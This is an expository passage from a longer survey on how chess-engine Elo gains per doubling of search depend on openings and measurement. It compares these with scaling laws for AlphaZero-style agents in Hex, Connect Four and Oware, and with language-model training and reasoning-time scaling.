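Research on other games also shows that the rating range depends on the test conditions as much as on the game. In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) measured the range between the strongest and weakest programs in a fixed set. For NoGo, a variant of Go without captures, seven programs covered 263 points on a 6-by-6 board when the players chose the first move. With the best prescribed first move, they covered 358. The researchers also found that the differences between neighbouring players did not add up to the difference measured directly between the strongest and the weakest, although the Elo model requires the two to agree.

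Two limits are therefore possible. Perfect play sets one. The test games can set another much earlier if they start so far from a win for either side that many mistakes don't change the result. Muller compared this to testing players in games where one side starts a queen ahead. Even a weak program would win from there, so the results couldn't be used to judge its strength. He proposed starting games close to the boundary between a win and a draw instead.

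### Unbalanced openings and the Stockfish tests

Engine testers have adopted that idea by choosing openings that give one side a clear advantage. Each engine plays both sides of an opening, so neither benefits overall. According to Stockfish's FAQ, such openings can reduce draws considerably and increase rating differences. Stefan Pohl compiled a widely used set called Unbalanced Human Openings. In Pohl's *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, Stockfish drew only 49.5% of 25,000 games from these openings against engines that use large neural networks.

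Too much imbalance hides differences in another way, since the side with the advantage then wins both games of the pair and the engines finish 1–1. The Stockfish developers therefore also use a measure that counts pairs of games and leaves out those that end 1–1. If a, b, c and d are the numbers of pairs that an engine wins 2–0, wins 1½–½, loses ½–1½ and loses 0–2, then

game-pair Elo = 100 · log10( (2a + b) / (2d + c) )

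A difference of 100 on this scale, which is not the ordinary Elo scale, means that the weighted ratio of won pairs to lost pairs is 10 to 1.

*Useful data* gives the results of 16 matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, with 71,680 games in each. Stockfish 14 had one, four, six or eight times as much time as Stockfish 17. The matches therefore show how much extra time Stockfish 14 needs to catch up, and comparing those at four and eight times gives the value of a doubling. The next table shows how many points Stockfish 14 gained from that doubling.

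| Stockfish 14's time before and after | Openings | Ordinary Elo | Game-pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40+0.4 to 80+0.8 | Balanced | 26 | 61 |
| 40+0.4 to 80+0.8 | Unbalanced | 59 | 57 |
| 240+2.4 to 480+4.8 | Balanced | 12 | 53 |
| 240+2.4 to 480+4.8 | Unbalanced | 42 | 48 |

With this many games, the standard errors of the ordinary Elo gains are about one point. The gain in the longer games from balanced openings was only 12 points, but those openings hid most of the improvement. In the match at 480+4.8, 92% of the pairs ended 1–1. Among the rest, the doubling reduced Stockfish 17's ratio of won to lost pairs from 10:1 to 3:1, so Stockfish 14 was clearly playing better.

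From short to long games, the gain per doubling fell by more than half with balanced openings. With unbalanced openings it fell by 30%, or by about 15% on the game-pair scale. Much of the decline in the usual figures therefore comes from how the gain is measured. The rest could come from the game itself or from how this program uses extra time, and these matches can't separate those causes.

When two engines have equal time, whether giving both more time increases or reduces the stronger one's lead depends on the measure. When the time control was lengthened from 10+0.1 to 60+0.6, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 fell from 108 to 72 points with balanced openings and stayed at about 165 with unbalanced ones. On the game-pair scale, the lead rose from 155 to 205 with balanced openings and from 185 to 221 with unbalanced ones. The developers call this scale nearly independent of the openings,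 but that is only roughly true for the shorter games.

They also compare the versions without a rating formula, by finding how many times as much time the older version needs to match the newer one. In the short games it needed about 6 times as much. For the long games they estimate about 16 times, an extrapolation because they tested only up to 8.

These factors allow a rough estimate for Stockfish 17. In the short games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to match it, and that longer time lies between the two in the first rows of the table. If both versions gain equally from extra time when they are equally strong, doubling Stockfish 17's time from 10+0.1 adds about 25 points with balanced openings and about 60 with unbalanced ones.

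In the long games, even with eight times as much time, Stockfish 14 was still 7 points behind with balanced openings and 46 behind with unbalanced ones. One more doubling should close the gap, so 7 and 46 points are reasonable guesses for what Stockfish 17 gains from a doubling at 60+0.6. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is somewhat stronger and probably gains slightly less.

Another of the developers' tests supports the assumption that stronger versions gain less. Versions 7 to 15 played a tournament with 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move, alongside a second copy of each version with a 20% time handicap. With unbalanced openings, the handicap lowered Stockfish 7's rating by about 38 Elo points and Stockfish 15's by about 25. The difference between versions was similar with one set of balanced openings and smaller with another. Most of the decline in the handicap's effect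 came after version 11, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

In the developers' long matches, at a million nodes per second and 60 moves per game, Stockfish 14 went from about 6 million to 13 million nodes per move. It gained 12 or 42 Elo points, depending on the openings. Some readers of engine tests have nevertheless concluded that more speed no longer helps. Uski, in *The Stockfish ELO problem*, took a test with up to 256 million nodes per move to mean that Stockfish practically reaches its maximum after 10 million.

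In March 2026, Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top engines gain almost nothing from a doubling, but gave no match results. Blass had reported a small test in Schröder's discussion in 2021, in which a development version of Stockfish, running on seven cores at 300+3, played a copy of itself with a tenth of the time. It won 3–0 with 37 draws, a gain of 26 Elo points for 3.3 doublings, or 8 per doubling. Forty games are too few to establish that figure, but it is close to the estimate for balanced openings in long games. A doubling at similar speeds is still worth more than 40 points from unbalanced openings.

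## Scaling laws in board games with learned evaluation, 2017 to 2026

### The chess rule as a power law

Researchers who study neural networks usually write scaling laws as power laws, in which performance is proportional to computation raised to a fixed exponent. Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling looks different, but it is a power law too. Suppose two copies of a program spend computation C1 and C2 on each move, and the odds equal the ratio of the two raised to a power α:

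w / (1 − w) = (C1 / C2)^α

The Elo formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 400, so the rating difference is 400 · α · log10(C1 / C2). For a doubling, the logarithm is 0.301, and therefore

Elo per doubling = 120.4 · α

| Points per doubling | α | Odds with twice the computation | Score with twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 60 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 59% |
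| 14 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 52% |

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) derives the same equivalence from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In that model, every player has a strength γ, and player i scores γi / (γi + γj) on average against player j. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ. If ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, C, then γ grows as a power law, C^α. Neumann and Gros suggest that researchers sometimes overlooked scaling laws in games because Elo ratings are already logarithmic.

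A constant Elo gain per doubling means that α stays fixed. What chess researchers call diminishing returns is a fall in α as computation grows. Houdini's α, for example, fell from about 2.5 to 0.66.

An exponent of 1 describes a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2,000 and the other 1,000, each of the 3,000 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. This holds whatever distribution the numbers come from. *When Agents Slow Down*, a 2026 study of language-model agents, uses the resulting slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation as a reference. According to the study, a steeper curve shows a gain in efficiency over independent attempts, and a flatter curve shows a loss. Belle gained 88 to 100 points per doubling, slightly below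 the reference slope, which is about 120 points per doubling.

### AlphaZero and training compute

Programmers wrote the evaluation functions of Belle and Deep Blue by hand, so search was the only computation they could vary. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learns its evaluation before it plays, so training compute can be varied too.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search runs a series of simulations, each following moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that have rarely been tried. AlphaZero starts with random network weights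 and plays itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next searches.

AlphaZero trained on chess for 700,000 steps, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. At one second per move, it passed the 2016 version of Stockfish after 300,000 steps, or four hours. At one minute per move, the fully trained program won 28 of 100 games against that version and drew the rest, a lead of 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

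Silver and colleagues also plotted the ratings of AlphaZero and Stockfish against thinking time, relative to Stockfish at 40 milliseconds per move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time, and they took this as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. They noted that draws compress the chess ratings.

AlphaZero's steeper curve is weaker evidence about the two search methods than it seems. AlphaZero examined about 3,200 positions in 40 milliseconds, while Stockfish examined about 2.8 million. Engines like Houdini gain several times as much Elo from doubling a search of a few thousand positions as from doubling one of a few million, so AlphaZero may have gained more partly because it was at an earlier point on its curve. The programs also ran on different hardware, so equal time did not mean equal computation.

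### Jones's experiments with Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how strength depends on training compute in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has no draws, and its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. Jones used boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9.

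Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each agent played 1,024 games against every other. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones set its rating to zero. The best agents scored about 50% against it. All the training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics processors.

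For each board, Jones took the highest rating that any agent had reached with a given amount of training. These points form a flat stretch at the level of random play, then a straight climb, then another flat stretch at perfect play. One formula with five fitted numbers describes all seven boards:

R = 510 · log10(C) − 430 · n − 4,400

Here C is training compute in arithmetic operations and n is the board's width. The rating ranges from 570 − 270n for random play to zero for perfect play. On the 9-by-9 board, it starts to rise from about −1,860 points at about 4 × 10^12 operations and reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10^16. Each increase of one in board width multiplies the training compute needed for perfect play by seven.

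Jones writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo points with each step in board size, but the fitted formula gives 270. The lower figure agrees better with the gap of about 2,000 points that Jones reports for the 9-by-9 board.

The slope of 510 points per tenfold increase is 154 per doubling, or an α of about 1.3. Jones summarised this as an agent with twice the training winning about two-thirds of its games, and noted the resemblance to the contest with random numbers. The match is approximate, since a 154-point advantage gives a score of 71%. In a second evaluation, every agent played only against one top-rated agent, which avoids the assumption that odds multiply. The slope was noisier, at 600 points per tenfold increase, which gives a score of 74% with twice the training. Doubling the training in Hex therefore seems to have helped somewhat more than doubling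 the number of independent attempts would.

Jones then fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict results on the larger ones. The prediction error shrank exponentially as the fit included more small boards. Chess forecasters had only extrapolated to faster machines playing the same game. Jones showed that experiments using little compute could also predict the compute needed to play a harder game. Performance also rose without sudden jumps that might have marked the discovery of a key idea.

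Perfect play limits all of these curves, but nobody knows where that limit is in chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that strength in games without a known best strategy may be unbounded, depending on the game and how often it can end in a draw.

### Exchanging training for search

The main Hex experiment used a search of 64 nodes per move. On the 9-by-9 board, Jones also tested snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes and found how much search each level of training needed to reach a given rating. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search, until the search was down to a single node.

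This exchange rate gives a rough estimate of the Elo gain per doubling of search. If ten times the training adds 510 points, then 15 times the search, or 3.9 doublings, adds the same, which is about 130 points per doubling. The estimate applies only to the middle of the range, because each snapshot's rating changed little with search at either end.

Jones had thought that search took much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. In the measurements, a tenfold increase in one replaces roughly a tenfold increase in the other. But an agent trains once and searches again on every move, so the better choice depends on how many games it will play.

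### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on two other games and varied network size separately. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles, rotating a quarter of the board after each move. The networks had hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and the agents ran 300 simulations per move. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times, which produced 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

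| What varied | α, Connect Four | α, Pentago | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 105 |
| Training compute, with the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 66 |

The exponents are nearly the same in Connect Four and Pentago, although Connect Four has at most seven moves per position and Pentago has up to 288. Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games might share exponents. Jones's Hex results don't fit that pattern, since the exponent for training compute in Hex was about 1.3. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but mention the type of game and network design as possible causes. Jones varied both the depth and the width of the networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width.

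The two exponents determine how to divide a training budget between network size and training length. Strength grows as size^0.88 when training is unlimited and as compute^0.55 when the network has the best size for its budget. The best size must therefore grow as compute^(0.55/0.88), or about compute^0.62. With ten times the computation, the network should be about four times as large and train about 2.4 times as long. The best sizes in the experiments closely matched this prediction.

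By the same formula, the networks DeepMind used for AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero were up to a hundred times too small for their training compute. That conclusion is speculative, since chess and Go are much larger games and DeepMind's networks had a different structure. During play, however, a smaller network can run more simulations with the same computation. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four agent equal computation per move, strength no longer increased at the usual rate beyond a certain network size.

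Ratings stopped rising near perfect play in these games too. Using a program that solves Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that ratings levelled off only when agents were within about 10 points of the solver. They also tested whether the agents' ratings were inflated because they all played alike. Ratings from matches against weakened versions of the solver gave almost the same exponent for network size.

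A single exponent is easier to find on the Elo scale than on some others. Average reward in single-player tasks, for example, does not necessarily vary smoothly with computation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used a version of the Elo scale even for these tasks, rating trained agents through simulated two-player games.

### Where larger networks play worse

The straight line can also bend downwards well before agents reach perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players move and capture seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell. Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the decline was not caused by reaching perfect play.

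They looked for an explanation in how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, the second most common position occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on, a pattern that linguists know as Zipf's law for words. The agents predicted results best in the most frequent positions. These are mostly openings, which are the hardest to solve by calculation.

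In Oware and checkers, captured pieces leave the board, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most frequent in training. The larger Oware networks predicted these late positions better than the smaller ones did, but were worse at early positions. The largest network first improved at early positions, then got worse at them as training continued. Getting better at late positions but worse at early ones weakens an agent, because search can handle a nearly empty board with little help from the network but depends on the network's evaluation in the opening.

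The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Removing all the late positions from training did not solve the problem, and the pattern was harder to see in checkers. Neumann and Gros argue that chess and Go avoid this kind of convergence because games often end with many pieces still on the board, but they did not train agents on either game.

Their experiments with Connect Four also showed that α, the exponent for network size, depends on the test games. They varied how randomly the trained agents chose moves, within a range where the probability of playing a best move stayed constant. α still changed, as did the frequencies of the positions. Similarly, the gain per doubling in chess depends on the openings.

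### More search with a fixed network

Other experiments kept the network fixed and varied only the search, as early chess researchers did with their programs. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the ratings of several versions of the program KataGo rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of search. The lines for different networks have similar shapes, but those for better networks are higher. Better training and more search therefore add rating points almost independently, which means that their effects on strength multiply in the Bradley–Terry model.

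For the latest KataGo network, 8 simulations per move added about 325 Elo points over playing without search, and 512 added about 1,762. The six doublings from 8 to 512 added about 240 points each on average, or an α of 2. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reports almost the same gain from a match in crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Doubling the search from 800 to 1,600 simulations added 241 points, with an error of 89. But in Connect Four, *AlphaViT* (2024) reports that Monte Carlo tree search gained nothing from a doubling to 3,200 simulations, and only about 30 points from going to 6,400.

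*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) covers a much wider range of search in chess. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style program from random weights in 2.5 days on one computer with eight graphics processors, rented for $43.20. The program played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, whose search was limited to fixed numbers of nodes with known ratings. The next table gives the gains calculated from those ratings, counting play without search as one search.

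| Searches per move | Rating | Points per doubling since the row above | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 | 0.34 |

The last tenfold increase added 137 points, compared with 469 for the increase from 100 to 1,000. Each gain per doubling after the first has a 95% margin of about 20 points, so the drop after 1,000 searches is real, but the further drop from 57 to 41 could be chance. Part of the decline may come from searching lines in parallel. To save time, the program explored 4 lines at once at 10,000 searches and 16 at 100,000, so it chose some lines before it had the results of others.

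Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) to imitate the full one. The small network was no stronger with 100,000 searches (2,873 Elo) than the full network with 1,000 (2,925), though each of its searches needed less computation. Further training improved the full network little. Braun expected perhaps tens of points from continuing, and thought a gain of hundreds would require changes such as a much larger network or deeper searches during training.

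### Search, data and network size compared

In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) ranked search well ahead of training data, and data ahead of network size. Alsakka trained a network of 3.45 million parameters on up to 394 million positions evaluated by Stockfish, then measured the effect of each resource in games against Stockfish at several strengths. Alsakka posted the text of the white paper on the computer chess forum TalkChess in July 2026.

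| Change | Points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From no search to 800 simulations | 286 | 30 |
| From 800 to 12,800 simulations | 233 | 58 |
| Eight times as much training data | about 90 | 30 |
| Twice as many parameters, with all the data | 32 | 32 |

The total gain from search, 519 points, is far larger than the error. The rest of the ranking is much less certain, because each rating has a margin of error of roughly 75 to 115 points. Alsakka concludes that more parameters added nothing measurable, but the gain of 32 points has a margin of about 110, so it is compatible with both zero and the 105 points per doubling that Neumann and Gros found in their smaller games. Alsakka acknowledges that the larger networks may also have needed longer training. The gain from data is also smaller than its margin.

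Alsakka's follow-up shows that these ratings can be misleading. By these ratings, a search that narrowed its choice of moves in stages seemed to match the ordinary search while running 4.8 times as fast. In a direct match of thousands of games, it was about 200 points weaker with the same number of simulations and no better with the same time.

The four doublings from 800 to 12,800 simulations added 46, 59, 64 and 64 Elo points. Alsakka reads this as a constant gain of about 55 points with no sign of levelling off. The margins of error are wide enough that the gain could equally be falling, as it does in Braun's results, where each doubling between 1,000 and 10,000 searches added an average of 57 points.

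### Returns that rise before they fall

The exponent α can also rise before diminishing returns set in, as it did in Althoefer's experiments with random playouts. The program tries every legal move, plays k random games after each one, and picks the move with the best average result. It then plays against a copy that uses 2k random games per move. The following results are for the connection game ConHex, with 2,000 games per match.

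| Random games per move, weaker side | Weaker side's score | Points gained by doubling | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 92 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 32% | 131 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 27% | 173 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 23% | 210 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 21% | 230 | 1.91 |
| 32 | 22% | 220 | 1.83 |
| 64 | 27% | 173 | 1.44 |
| 128 | 33% | 123 | 1.02 |
| 256 | 42% | 56 | 0.47 |
| 512 | 45% | 35 | 0.29 |

Althoefer calls the dip in the weaker side's score a basin. At one edge both copies play almost at random, and at the other they choose nearly the same moves, so doubling helps most in between.

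A tiny game proves that this can happen without any measurement error. Player A can win at once or move to a position where player B has n possible moves, one of which wins for B while the others lose. B always finds the winning move. A recognises the danger only if at least one random game happens to include it, and otherwise chooses between the two options by a coin flip. Let x = (1 − 1/n)^k be the chance that k random games all miss B's winning move. If the two copies take each side equally often, the weaker one scores

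q = 1/2 − x/4 + x²/4

With n = 100, the weaker copy scores 49.75% at k = 1, because both copies nearly always miss the danger. At k = 500 it scores 49.8%, because both nearly always see it. Its score is lowest, at 43.75%, when x = 1/2 and k is about 69. Althoefer gives the minimum as about 45.5% at a larger k, apparently because of an algebra error, but the formula does produce a basin.

In some games, the weaker side's score dips twice. In one such game, each player has four pawns that can only move straight ahead, and the first to get a pawn across the board wins. The best strategy is to keep moving the same pawn. Exact calculation shows the weaker side's score falling from 35.4% to 34.9%, rising to 35.7%, falling to 33.7% and then rising again. No single exponent can describe that curve, even though the game is trivial for a human.

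Althoefer left open whether alpha-beta search has basins too. In chess, Houdini's gains were already falling at 2,000 nodes per move, so any basin would lie below that. KataGo's figures suggest a basin for a program with a learned evaluation. If playing without search counts as one simulation, the first three doublings added about 108 points each, less than half the average of the next six. But a network that plays Go at professional level without search has already learned the game well, so the reason must differ from Althoefer's. Perhaps eight simulations are too few to change many of the network's first-choice moves.

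## The chess curve compared with language model scaling, 2020 to 2026

### What the 2020 and 2022 laws fitted

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Researchers measure its errors with the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69.

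Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows a power law in training compute, C:

L = (C0 / C)^0.05

Each doubling of the training computation C multiplies the loss by 0.966, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by 29%. The formula assumes that the trainer splits the computation optimally between model size and data. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that a trainer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

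Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computation. They traced part of their disagreement with the 2020 experiments to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to a model shrink during training. The 2020 experiments had used one schedule for every model, so the loss partway through a run was worse than that of a run planned to end there. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using as much computation as the older model Gopher, with 280 billion. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

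Their formula separates the effects of a small model and of too little data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) for any compute budget. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), α is about 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, which makes the ratio about 20.

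Later work has qualified that ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites research in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers also deliberately far exceed the ratio when training small models, because small models are cheaper to run. Chess programmers faced a similar choice between adding knowledge to a program and making it search faster.

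Research on chess search speed and on language model scaling asked similar questions, but neither founding paper on language model scaling presents its curve as a successor to the chess one. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier power laws from language processing and deep learning, but no work on computer chess. Hoffmann and colleagues review only research on neural networks.

### Reasoning models and inference compute

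Reasoning models resemble chess search more closely than either scaling law does. These language models write out a long chain of steps before answering, and a user can let them write more tokens per answer without retraining them, much as Thompson let Belle search deeper without otherwise changing it. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy on AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of inference compute.

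*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same shape for 19 models, each answering with a single chain of reasoning. Accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of arithmetic operations per question, then levels off. It levels off before 10^16 operations per question on two easier mathematics tests, and at much higher counts on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each point on the chart is a different model, so the slope reflects differences in model quality as well as the effect of computation, as it did in Newborn's 1978 comparison of chess programs.

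Scores that level off near the top of a test are also ambiguous. Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points with every doubling of search speed and always plays the same opponent. It needs 4.8 doublings to raise its score from 20% to 80%, but the next 4.8 raise it only to 98.5%. The percentage curve flattens even though the rating gain per doubling stays the same. A plateau well below 100% is better evidence that extra computation has stopped helping.

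*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) keeps the model fixed, as the self-play experiments did. Two open 32-billion-parameter models attempted 60 AIME problems with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. At 500 tokens they solved 28.2% and 24.8%. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, 4.6 doublings above the smallest budget, and then fell.

The same study found that each extra 500 tokens added less accuracy than the last. A logarithmic curve would show the same pattern, because going from 500 to 1,000 tokens doubles the budget, while going from 11,500 to 12,000 adds about 4%. Accuracy also fell beyond 12,000 tokens, which is evidence against a logarithmic curve, because a constant gain per doubling would keep accuracy rising. But the study used 60 problems, so each one counts for 1.7 percentage points, and a small fall could be chance.

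Other experiments suggest that the fall depends on how a model uses its tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that prolonging a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" too many times lowered accuracy, whereas running several separate chains in parallel gave better results. For *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best everywhere, but the best method for each type of model scored steadily higher as the compute budget grew.

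A single chain of reasoning can therefore become too long even when a larger compute budget, used well, still helps. This never happened in the chess ladders, where the copy with more search finished ahead at every depth and speed.

### What a logarithmic axis conceals

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that many people misread charts like OpenAI's. These charts put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line means that steady gains require exponentially more compute. Most logarithmic charts use that scale on the vertical axis, where a straight line means that the result grows exponentially.

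Ord's main example is o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy. A version tuned for the benchmark solved 76% at a low compute setting and 88% at a high one. The low setting cost about $20 per puzzle and the high setting about $3,000, while an untrained person would charge about $3. The 12-point gain took 150 times as much money, or 7.2 doublings, an average of 1.7 percentage points per doubling.

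The odds of solving a puzzle rose from 3.2:1 to 7.3:1. Under the Elo formula, this corresponds to 146 rating points, or 20 per doubling. The comparison with chess is rough because it treats puzzles as opponents and uses only two settings of one model. It shows only that this part of the curve was flatter than in most chess experiments.

The published chart has no results for o1 and o3 at the same cost, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the larger budget. Ord estimated that costs would fall by a factor of about four a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in five years. About ten weeks later, Ord (2025) reported that the estimated cost of the low setting had risen tenfold, to $200, and presumed that the high setting now cost $30,000. At the same rate, the larger gap would take more than six years to close. Epoch AI's *How persistent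 is the inference cost burden* estimates that costs fall faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which would close the gap in four to six years. It cautions that the trend could slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models that drive it.

A language model can cost more to run because its tasks are larger, even if it uses no more computation for the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term inference scaling for cases where the cost rises relative to what a human would charge. Similarly, a chess program uses twice as much computation in a game of 120 moves as in one of 60, but it does not search any deeper.

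Brute force also requires exponentially more compute for steady gains. Ord cites an experiment in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those results also lie close to a straight line between about 20% and 80% of problems solved. The shape of o1's curve therefore doesn't show whether its reasoning works better than repeated attempts. Measuring the slope would help, and for games the contest between random numbers, at 120 Elo points per doubling, is a useful reference.

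Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher plateau better evidence of progress than the same curve shifted towards lower cost, and gives alpha-beta search as an example. With 38 moves per chess position, plain minimax needs 5.2 doublings of search speed for each extra ply, so a ply worth 200 Elo points yields 38 points per doubling. Alpha-beta finds the same move with half as many doublings, which raises the gain to 76 points per doubling.

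Between versions 14 and 17, Stockfish became stronger at a given thinking time and also began to gain more from extra time. Version 14 needed a larger multiple of version 17's time to match it in long games than in short ones. If the curve had only shifted, the multiple would have been the same in both.

### Did chess researchers mistake a logarithm for a plateau?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, suspects that chess researchers mistook a logarithm or a power law for flattening in tests of Belle, Thompson's chess machine. Thompson stopped at shallow depths because deeper searches took too long, and he apparently never returned to the question. Gwern would not be surprised if Belle had continued to scale like the agents in Jones's Hex experiments.

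This criticism is fair for Belle's own matches, since 20 games each were too few to establish a bend. But Thompson measured points per ply, and on that scale any real decline is a departure from a logarithmic curve. He therefore avoided the simplest version of the mistake, which is to plot ratings against raw computation and see the curve flatten. The comparison with Jones is also loose, because Jones's Hex curve describes training compute and Belle's describes search.

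Later engines provide a better test. The next table shows how much the Elo gain per doubling fell with each further doubling, and the equivalent figures for language model loss. The Stockfish rows use the doublings that the developers measured in short and long games.

| Curve | What doubles | Fall in the gain with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic curve | – | 0% |
| Houdini 3 | Nodes per move | 13% |
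| Komodo 9.3 | Time | 14% |
| Stockfish 14, balanced openings | Time | 26% |
| Stockfish 14, unbalanced openings | Time | 12% |
| Stockfish 14, game-pair scale | Time | 5 to 6% |
| Language model loss, 2020 formula | Training compute | 3% |
| Language model loss, 2022 formula | Training compute | 11% |

A logarithmic curve clearly does not fit the results for Komodo or for Houdini, whose gain per doubling fell from 303 Elo points to 79. Stockfish's gains still decline somewhat on every scale.

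A power law does much better. If each gain is a fixed percentage smaller than the one before, the rating follows

R = Rmax − K / C^b

For Houdini, b is about 0.2. The curve through its first and last gains predicts 155 points for the middle doubling, and the measured gain was 156. The 2022 loss formula has the same shape. With both exponents at 0.35 and the best division of the compute budget, the loss above E falls as 1/C^0.175. The closeness of 0.2 and 0.175 is probably a coincidence, because ratings and losses are such different quantities.

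Gwern is partly right. The gains in these ladders decline gradually, without the bend that readers of the Belle results placed at depth 6 or at a rating of 2000, and a gradual decline is a poor reason to give up on speed. But the gains do decline, which is what Heinz and others meant by diminishing returns. Few of them claimed that the curve had reached a plateau.

The formula should not serve as a forecast. Both curves described the measurements well in the range tested, but they differ beyond it. If Houdini's gains kept falling by 13% per doubling, further doublings would add about 530 points in total, however fast the computer. Scorpio's ratings fitted the logarithm of depth, which has no limit.

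### The comparison point by point

| | Chess self-play | Loss laws | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation varied | Search for each move | Training | Tokens for each answer |
| Measure | Rating difference between copies | Loss on text kept out of training | Share of problems solved |
| Needs an opponent | Yes | No | No |
| Limit | Perfect play | Unpredictability of text | 100% of the test |

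All three curves show steady gains from exponential increases in computing power, as do curves in other fields. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more rating points in Go, close to the 242 in chess. In weather forecasting, it was associated with three-day predictions that were a third of a degree more accurate. They contrast this pattern with the power laws that economists usually assume. For chess and Go, the contrast comes from the logarithmic rating scale, since 242 points per tenfold increase is a power law with an exponent of 0.6 when strength is measured in odds. For weather, the contrast is real because degrees of temperature are not a logarithmic scale.

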